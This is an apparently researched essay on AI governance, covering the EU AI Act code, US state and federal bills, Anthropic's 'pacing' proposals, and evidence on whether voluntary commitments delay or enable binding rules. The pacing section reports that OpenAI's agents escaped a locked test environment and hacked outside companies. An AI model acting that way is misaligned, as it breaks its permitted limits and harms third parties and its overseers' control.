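In July 2025 the European Union asked companies to sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how developers can meet the requirements of the AI Act, a binding law already in force, on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign, and from August 2026 the European Commission could fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking it.

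About two dozen companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A company's complaints about the rules evidently did not reliably predict whether it would refuse to sign. Google signed while warning that the rules could slow AI development in Europe, and the French developer Mistral signed about a week after joining other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act.

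Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the copyright provisions overreach. Its objection to those provisions is weak evidence of how seriously it took the dangers of AI.

Refusing the code also relieved companies of fewer obligations than refusing SB 1047 would have. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing mostly gave companies a simpler way to prove compliance, which helps explain why so many that disliked the Act signed.

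### State laws and the money behind them

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European rules, and Meta called the finished law a positive step. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Neither law lets officials block a model's release.

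Leading the Future, a political fund that wants a single light-touch national framework in place of state AI laws, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

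Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023. Meta spent about $26 million, though on many subjects besides AI. These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic's donation is more informative because it supports laws that would bind Anthropic, but those laws would also bind its rivals, so the donation does not prove that Anthropic is making a sacrifice.

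### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Days later, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

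Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would have made developers submit to outside evaluators who met federal standards. Anthropic then wrote a bill of its own, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
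- The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that evaluators could certify themselves, so developers could choose the least demanding one. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of allowing it. Hashim adds that FRONTIER would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, and that Anthropic's draft was better than FRONTIER on company security and automated AI research.

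Anthropic had reason to fear an agency that could stop its models at will, because the government had designated it a supply chain risk only months earlier. A court hearing protects a company against that kind of treatment, but it would also have protected a reckless company from a well-founded order, and speed matters if no one can act until the risk is imminent. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that a company long seen as promoting safety had found itself on the defensive.

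Transformer reported that by early December Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which would override stronger state laws. Congress had not passed any of them. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties and by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

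### The argument over pace

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare the means to slow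 down but were not yet calling for a slowdown. The request would have required almost no sacrifice from their employers.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI down. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and that the OpenAI break-in showed what a misaligned group of agents might do once it was more capable. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step alone. Amodei wrote that the second needed the government's help, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

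*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Altman, Hassabis and Musk were among the backers. The US government was less interested. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". The White House accord that followed on 29 September set no limits on speed. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October many in Washington saw AI executives as a political liability.

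Amodei put forward more definite rules on 30 November. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for a federal law that would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally
- testing by government agencies or by organisations they license
- evaluators inside every frontier company
- a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model could help build later ones
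- government power to block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk

He also said that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His position was considerably tougher on state laws, licensed testers and the power to block models than the draft that had leaked six weeks earlier.

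Anthropic adopted a shorter wait than the one its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended for everybody. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the start of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

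### Would the waits slow anything down?

Several forecasters have estimated the effect. Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first two rows below are Lifland's median estimates, and the third is from Gould and Bostock.

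| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from the proposed legal wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A made-up example shows why the delays are this size. Suppose each new model makes research 50 per cent faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations they lose 120 days. With a 14-day wait they lose less than five days per generation, or 28 in all.

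In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". On these estimates, a 60-day wait would gain about four months. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the inadequacy of 14 days left him nearly speechless (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The estimates all depend on one forecasting model, and its developers stress that its uncertainty is wide. If AI speeds up research less than they assume, the waits matter less, but the danger they address is also smaller.

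Lifland's model puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because other research continues during it, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei could still be right to call the cost "very substantial", because reaching customers six weeks late can hurt a company even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The delay may also have made Anthropic safer in ways the model leaves out. The company says it used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

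### The case against the November plan

Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Noah (2026) made a related case from the left in September in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticising Trump for rejecting regulation but warning against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

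The worry is well founded, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If risk assessments and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.14 per cent of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in February 2026, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California did by placing the main duties of SB 53 on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same cost would be less than 4 per cent. Exemptions do not help with the more political form of capture, in which the companies that write the rules know best where the loopholes are, and Anthropic's October draft made that fear look reasonable.

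The objection about competition with China is harder to answer. An American law would not slow Chinese developers. If the United States were eight months ahead, a rule that delayed it by 126 days would use up about half the lead, and if Chinese companies caught up, they might take fewer precautions. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but argues that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, such as by controlling exports of advanced chips. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than any American lead, so he would pause now and seek a deal with China. Both sides agree that the United States can't wait very long on its own.

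The proposed wait would require someone to decide which models count as much more capable and which work counts as research on improving AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that it is very easy to support the idea of pacing but much harder to defend any of the "many flawed mechanisms" for it. Lifland would prefer limits on the computing power companies spend on AI research. So people can share Amodei's goal and urgency and still reject his rule. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the rule was received coolly outside Anthropic.

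### Conditional cooperation, advantage or caution?

Anthropic's choice of 14 days for itself, while proposing 60 to 90 for everyone, looks like conditional cooperation. The company accepts a small burden alone, offers to accept a larger one under a common rule, and has let in evaluators who can check what it does. But a conditional cooperator should also be able to say what would lead it to do more, and Amodei has said only that the 14 days may grow. A free rider could also make the same offer, knowing that Congress was unlikely to accept it.

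The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below their $83 offering price. On the morning of the announcement they were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not clearly react badly to the delay.

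Others have seen the campaign as a way to save money. In September, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. A shared slowdown would let every leading company spend less without losing its place. But the ten companies in the earlier example also gained by adopting a safety measure together, and that did not make the measure less useful. A commercial motive is a reason to check the details of a proposal. The wait would most hurt whichever company had the best new model, since its rivals could catch up in the meantime, so a company sure of its lead would have little to gain from proposing it.

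Caution about an untried rule and conditional cooperation explain the choice of 14 days equally well. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, agrees that practising is useful. An experiment would be more convincing with published measures of success, such as how much the wait slowed research and what evaluators found during it.

The October draft is the strongest evidence against the generous readings. Anthropic wanted a common rule that would bind everyone, but it wrote one that the government could seldom use. Its dispute with the Trump administration could be an innocent explanation, and the November essay also calls for a "well-defined administrative process" before the government can block a model. But the essay doesn't commit anyone to a legal text, and Anthropic published its tougher position only after advocates had attacked the weaker one.

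We can infer less from other companies' conduct. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited its new Gemini model's gains to AI improving itself. The proposed wait would restrict this method, which any company would be free to use until a law applied to all of them.

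## Do voluntary promises delay binding rules or lead to them?

Voluntary promises can delay binding rules or lead to them. In most of the experiments, people who heard about a modest voluntary step became less willing to support a law or a tax. Yet campaigners have sometimes used a weak promise to win a stronger one years later. The same promise could have both effects, because the experiments measure individuals' responses within minutes, while the historical cases follow organised groups over a decade. The White House accord on AI, for example, could postpone a federal law or become a first draft of one.

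### When companies regulate themselves

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond when companies voluntarily limit the harm they do to the environment. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The activists, whom the researchers reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon, should have been among the hardest to placate.

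People can have good reason to support a law less once a voluntary programme exists, so a drop in support doesn't prove that the companies fooled them. Suppose a law would cost an industry $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm. If a voluntary programme already prevents $12 million of that harm, the law would prevent only $8 million more and is no longer worth its cost. If the programme prevents only $3 million, the law would still prevent another $17 million, and the case for it is nearly as strong. The programmes in the experiments were modest, so at least some participants probably overestimated how much harm they prevented.

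Other teams have tested the idea with mixed results. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer used a Swiss referendum on how companies behave abroad, and their conclusion is the title of their paper, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021). In the United States, two studies in Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announcing a change such as a switch to cage-free eggs could increase support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. An announcement may both alert people to a problem and reassure them that somebody is dealing with it.

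Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, used a survey experiment to test whether exposing hollow promises undoes the reassurance they give. Accusations that companies were exaggerating their environmental record changed people's attitudes, but changed their views on regulation only modestly.

### When a painless option is available

In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularise "nudges", remarked that people who feared nudges would displace stronger policies could cite only an opinion piece. George Loewenstein, who had co-written that piece, set out with two colleagues to supply the evidence. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six studies of what happens when people can choose a nudge as well as a tax.

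The main nudge was to enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The tax was 40 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. Some people could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Later studies changed the order of the questions instead. The table shows the percentage who supported the tax.

| What people considered | Tax alone or first | Nudge also available or first |
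|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 70 | 55 |
| Carbon tax, repeat study | 72 | 63 |
| Carbon tax, with higher heating and transport costs mentioned | 46 | 38 |
| Same costly tax, new participants | 45 | 26 |
| Same costly tax, but the nudge was about pensions | 44 | 44 |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 76 | 59 |
| Higher social security tax, with a pension nudge | 59 | 41 |

Participants could support both policies. The pension nudge left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so a simple dislike of adopting two policies at once cannot explain the effect. The effect was nearly as strong among the policy graduates, although more than half had held jobs in which they influenced policy. These graduates rated the emissions nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, even though the tax would cut emissions far more.

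Correcting that belief removed the effect. In the last study, 70 per cent supported the tax when they considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. Support for the tax was 72 per cent among people who saw the nudge first but also learned how little it would achieve, and 73 per cent when people learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at about 80 per cent in every group. This is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment with fewer than 200 people in each group, and the initial 10-point drop was small enough to be due to chance.

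The evidence for the drop in support for the tax is stronger. Two of the comparisons in the table (the repeat study and the one after it) were too weak to be convincing alone, but the environmental studies together show a clear fall of about 0.3 standard deviations. However, the same team ran all the replications, and the participants were voting on hypothetical policies.

### When people remember their own efforts

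After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan ran a national energy-saving campaign called *setsuden*. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* describes a survey Seth Werfel conducted there about four years later on energy and a higher carbon tax. Half the respondents ticked off the energy-saving things they had done during the campaign. The rest either read a description of the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it.

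People who got the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support the tax, whatever their politics, according to Stanford News (2017). They also put more weight on individual action than on government action. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) attributes the drop in support to a perception that progress is already sufficient. The experiment tested the effect of reminding people of past energy saving, so it doesn't show that saving energy itself reduces support.

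Similarly, in a New Zealand study of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, some participants first read about the importance of individual action on energy and waste. Landcare Research reports that this reduced their support for climate policies and was less likely to reduce their support for biodiversity policies. But Sparkman, Attari and Weber's *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs fell on individuals instead of industry.

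These results are compatible because a carbon tax and higher petrol prices both impose visible costs on individuals. They also suggest that a small sacrifice gives people a reason to refuse a larger one they already disliked. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) advises campaigners to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal, so that people don't think the small actions are enough.

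### Promises that campaigners used

Many governments have ratified human rights treaties and gone on abusing their citizens. Guatemala had ratified all six main UN human rights treaties by 1992, yet its abuses reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) argue in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* that these empty promises are still useful, because governments ratify to look respectable and activists then use the treaties' authority to embarrass them.

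They scored 153 countries each year from 1976 to 1999 on a scale from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression). They then estimated how a country's score depended on factors including its score the year before, its wealth, how democratic it was, how many of the six treaties it had ratified, and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to.

In the main model, ratifying all six treaties was associated with a fall of 0.41 in the index behind the score (0.069 per treaty), and membership of 1,000 more organisations with a rise of 0.3 (0.0003 per organisation). Both effects are small compared with that of the previous year's score, where an increase of one step raised the index by 1.46.

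The finding that ratifying countries behave worse has not held up well. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for differences between years, the treaty effect halved to 0.034 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Christopher Fariss's *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) offers a reason. The human rights scores come from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, whose writers have become stricter. A country that behaved the same in 1980 and 1999 could score worse in 1999, when it had probably ratified more treaties. Once Fariss corrected for this, ratification was associated with better treatment of citizens.

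The benefit of links to non-governmental organisations remained after adjusting for year, but this doesn't show that the treaties helped the activists, which would require evidence that activists achieve more where the government has made a promise. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui measured the two influences separately, and say that activists also affect countries that ratified nothing. Beth Simmons has argued that treaties matter most in countries with some experience of democratic accountability, where citizens have more ways to hold a government to its promises.

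The best-known case is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 governments signed in August 1975. The Soviet Union mainly wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and accepted a clause on human rights in return. The Act was not a treaty and carried no penalties, and the *Wall Street Journal* had urged President Ford not to go to the signing. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, probably because the authorities thought they had already crushed the dissidents.

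In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to report on whether the Soviet government was keeping the promises it had made in the Helsinki Final Act. Similar groups soon appeared elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. In Czechoslovakia, the dissidents of Charter 77 pointed out that their government had signed the Act and had just published two UN human rights treaties as Czechoslovak law. Demanding that officials obey their own laws was safer than demanding a new system, and harder for officials to answer.

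The Act also scheduled a meeting two years later to review progress, and more meetings followed. Snyder (2016) writes that these gave people who cared about the promises repeated chances to press Eastern European governments. The dissidents supplied the evidence, and Western diplomats raised it at these meetings.

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the human rights norms in the Act contributed directly to the end of communism in Eastern Europe. That is hard to establish. Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and had forced the Moscow group to disband by 1982. Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to use force could also explain what happened in 1989. But good evidence supports a more limited claim, that a promise its signatories expected to ignore gave a few isolated people a public standard and foreign allies.

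A promise can help legislators as well as critics, because it gives them a text to copy. For example, several American states have turned AI companies' own safety frameworks into a legal duty. In Switzerland, campaigners proposed making the UN's non-binding principles on business and human rights binding on Swiss companies. Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer (2022), in *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*, found that telling Swiss voters about such international norms raised support for regulation. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters backed the proposal, but it failed because most cantons voted against it. A milder law, mostly about reporting, took effect instead.

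In the same referendum campaign, companies' own initiatives could weaken support for a law while an international code strengthened it. This may be because an initiative describes what a company already does, whereas a code describes what the company ought to do and so draws attention to where it falls short. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

### What separates delay from preparation?

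Experiments suggest that a voluntary promise does less to displace a law when people know how little the promise achieves, and when some companies stay out of it. The second condition creates a trade-off for anyone designing a voluntary agreement. Companies willing to cooperate only if others do will want every rival to sign, but an agreement that everyone signs also reduces demand for a law the most.

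The evidence that independent critics matter is weaker, although the human rights data and the Helsinki case both suggest they do. Free countries have more activist groups and also treat their citizens better for other reasons, and statistical controls for democracy may not remove all of that difference. The evidence for regular review meetings comes from a few cases, including Helsinki and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members won a deadline for the test ban when they had to decide on extending the treaty.

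The idea that precise wording matters is closer to conjecture. Precise wording should help critics prove a breach, but the disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was very vague and still proved useful in 1995. Precision may matter more when critics have nothing to withhold and must rely on showing that somebody broke a promise.

The effect of a credible threat of law is harder to predict, because the threat also gives companies a reason to make promises. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of companies that face both regulators and boycotts. In this model, letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delays. If no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and activists gain.

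The law in the earlier example, which costs the industry 10 and prevents harm worth 20, shows why the threat can backfire. Suppose the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and a voluntary programme that costs 2 and prevents harm worth 3 would cut that chance to 20 per cent. If the law passes, it replaces the programme.

| | Expected cost to the industry | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
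| No programme | 5 | 10 |
| Voluntary programme | 3.6 | 6.4 |

Offering the programme benefits the industry at the public's expense. If the law had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, the public would prefer the programme, which would certainly prevent 3, while the chance of a law would prevent an expected 2. But the industry would then have no reason to offer the programme, because its expected cost from the law would be only 1. With these numbers, companies volunteer only when the public would do better to wait for the law.

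A voluntary promise can lead to binding rules if the threat of legislation remains. In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that their new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, and the Commission warned that it would propose a law if they failed. New cars sold in 2008 averaged about 154 grams. In 2009 the European Union adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, to apply in full from 2015. The promise may have delayed the law by a decade, but it also gave the EU a metric that the industry had accepted, ten years of data and clear evidence that the industry had missed its target.

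## Which designs let actors take on a cost together?

Agreements can remove the danger of going first in several ways. In 1998, Europe's carmakers promised cleaner cars as an industry, so no firm had to go first. A promise can also be written to take effect only once enough others have made it, or the parties can negotiate a single number that applies to all of them. If the measure is expensive, members probably also have to put those who stay out at a disadvantage.

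### Waiting for enough signatures

If one of the ten companies adopts the safety measure alone, it pays 10 and gets back 3, for a loss of 7. It loses nothing by signing a pact that takes effect only when enough others have signed. The table shows the result of each threshold if exactly the required number of companies signed.

| Signatures required | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
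|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 140 |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders | 200 |

A threshold of four gives the same stable pact as Barrett's model, in which no member gains by leaving but the six outsiders each receive 12 without contributing.

A threshold of ten leaves no room for free riding, but one refusal ends the pact. If each company independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, all ten would sign only 60 per cent of the time. The signatories may also not follow through on the threat to give up. If nine had signed and the tenth refused, the nine could drop the threshold, adopt the measure anyway and gain 17 each, while the tenth would gain 27. Under a threshold of four, if one company refused, the remaining three would lose 1 each by carrying on, so they would stop. Higher thresholds therefore work only if the signatories can't easily rewrite them.

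The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and 30 years after it opened for signature, nine of them still haven't. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by rich countries responsible for 55 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused, the others couldn't reach that figure without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. A threshold protects countries that sign early, but it also lets the last necessary signatory demand concessions.

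### One number for everyone

MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argued in *How to design climate negotiations* that individual pledges and reviews would not stop countries from free riding, but a common commitment ("I will if you will") could. They proposed a global carbon price.

Suppose each of the ten companies can spend any amount on safety, and every dollar spent brings 30 cents to each company. A company that raises its own spending by a dollar loses 70 cents. Now suppose each company proposes an amount, and all of them must spend the lowest amount proposed. If the company with the lowest proposal raises that minimum by a dollar, every company spends a dollar more, so it pays one dollar and gets back three. A company takes no risk by proposing a high figure, because it never has to spend more than the lowest proposal.

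Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested this with 500 people in Munich, in groups of four. In the main experiment, members differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from a group project. Members could stay out of the negotiations. Those who took part exchanged proposals for three minutes, made commitments, and then invested. The commitments were binding in some groups, while members of other groups could break them freely. The table gives investment as a percentage of the level that would have been best for the group.

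| What the group negotiated | Investment if binding | Investment if not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's own pledge | 45 | 34 |
| A separate amount for each member, which all had to accept | 48 | 34 |
| One minimum for all, set by the lowest proposal | 83 | 52 |

The single minimum did better without enforcement than individual pledges did with it. Over 80 per cent of people took part in the negotiations under each of the three rules, so the difference didn't come from people staying away. Groups that negotiated individual pledges agreed only 43 per cent of the time when the pledges were binding, probably because each member wanted the others to pay more.

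When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four members identical, separate amounts (58 per cent) worked about as well as the single minimum (57 per cent), and individual pledges still did worse (41 per cent). A single number thus makes each member's offer depend on the others' and lets unequal members avoid arguing about shares.

But 190 governments are harder to bring together than four people in a laboratory. If the lowest proposal binds everyone, one government can keep the price at zero by proposing zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this and suggest starting with a few large economies. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft add in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that each country could decide how to implement a common price.

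The same number can also burden parties very differently. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for instance, would burden the leading company most. If four companies proposed 14, 30, 60 and 90 days, all four would wait 14 days, the shortest period proposed.

### Charging those who stay out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed that a group of countries set a minimum domestic carbon price and put the same tariff on all goods from non-members. In its model, each of 15 regions joins only if it gains by doing so. The next table shows what the United States would gain or lose each year, in billions of dollars, if the other rich countries had joined a club with a price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

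| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend 11.9 billion on emissions cuts if it joined, while staying out would cost it 0.3 billion and still bring most of the benefit of other countries' cuts. With the tariff, joining becomes the better choice. Most of the 35.5 billion comes from taxing goods from the countries that still stay out, and Nordhaus assumes that they don't retaliate. But even without that income, the United States would lose only 1.2 billion by joining, compared with 8.6 billion by staying out.

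Nordhaus modelled a climate club under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. A 3 per cent tariff captured all the possible gains at carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, while a price of $50 needed about 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff didn't bring everyone in. When tariffs were medium, most countries preferred paying them to joining at $100, so the average global carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. Full participation at $25 would cut emissions by only 18 per cent, compared with 72 per cent at $100.

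A club can therefore support a moderate measure with a small penalty, but a strict one needs a penalty that would disrupt trade. In a later model, Bourany (2024) finds that an optimal club could include every country except a few fossil fuel producers, with a carbon price of $110 a tonne. An earlier draft of the paper paired a price of $100 with a tariff of 50 per cent.

The European Union has a narrower design, a carbon border charge that has applied since January 2026 to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay for the carbon dioxide released in making the goods, at the price European producers pay, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge starts at 2.5 per cent of its full level and reaches 100 per cent in 2034, as the EU withdraws free permits from its own producers. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon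 dioxide and the carbon price is €75 a tonne, the importer would owe €150 at the full rate but owes less than €4 for 2026.

The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, contrasts charges based on carbon content, such as the EU's, with Nordhaus's tariff on all imports. The EU's charge puts little pressure on a country that sells Europe no steel or cement. An exporter can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. But the charge gives governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they then keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, although it had other reasons too. The narrower charge is also easier to defend as equal treatment of foreign and European producers, though Russia still challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

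### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals combined several of these designs. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans.

Governments began with a framework, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed them to cooperate on research and share information but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

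In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to make cuts while most other large users made none. It came into force on 1 January 1989.

Members had to stop importing the chemicals from outsiders within a year, and later to stop selling to them and to stop buying products such as fridges that contained them. Suppose that, in the same way, each member of the ten companies' pact refuses to deal with outsiders, which costs each outsider 1 per member. Once eight have joined, an outsider gets 24 − 8 = 16 by staying out and 27 − 10 = 17 by joining. The last two therefore join. With all ten in, a company that left would fall from 20 to 18. Without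 the trade ban, each new member makes it no less tempting to stay out. With the ban, a pact that needs eight signatures can end up with ten. (This leaves out what members lose by giving up the trade.)

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 governments created a fund to pay these countries' extra costs, with an initial 160 million dollars and another 80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Payment would also work for the ten companies. A company always gains 7 more by staying out than by joining, so the four founders of a pact could pay each of the other six companies 7 to join. Each founder would then gain 9.5 instead of 2. But each paid company would gain 27, so every company would rather be paid to join than be a founder. The Montreal founders were the richest countries and had caused most of the damage, which made it easier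 to settle who should pay.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every member without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they moved from halving CFCs to ending their use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

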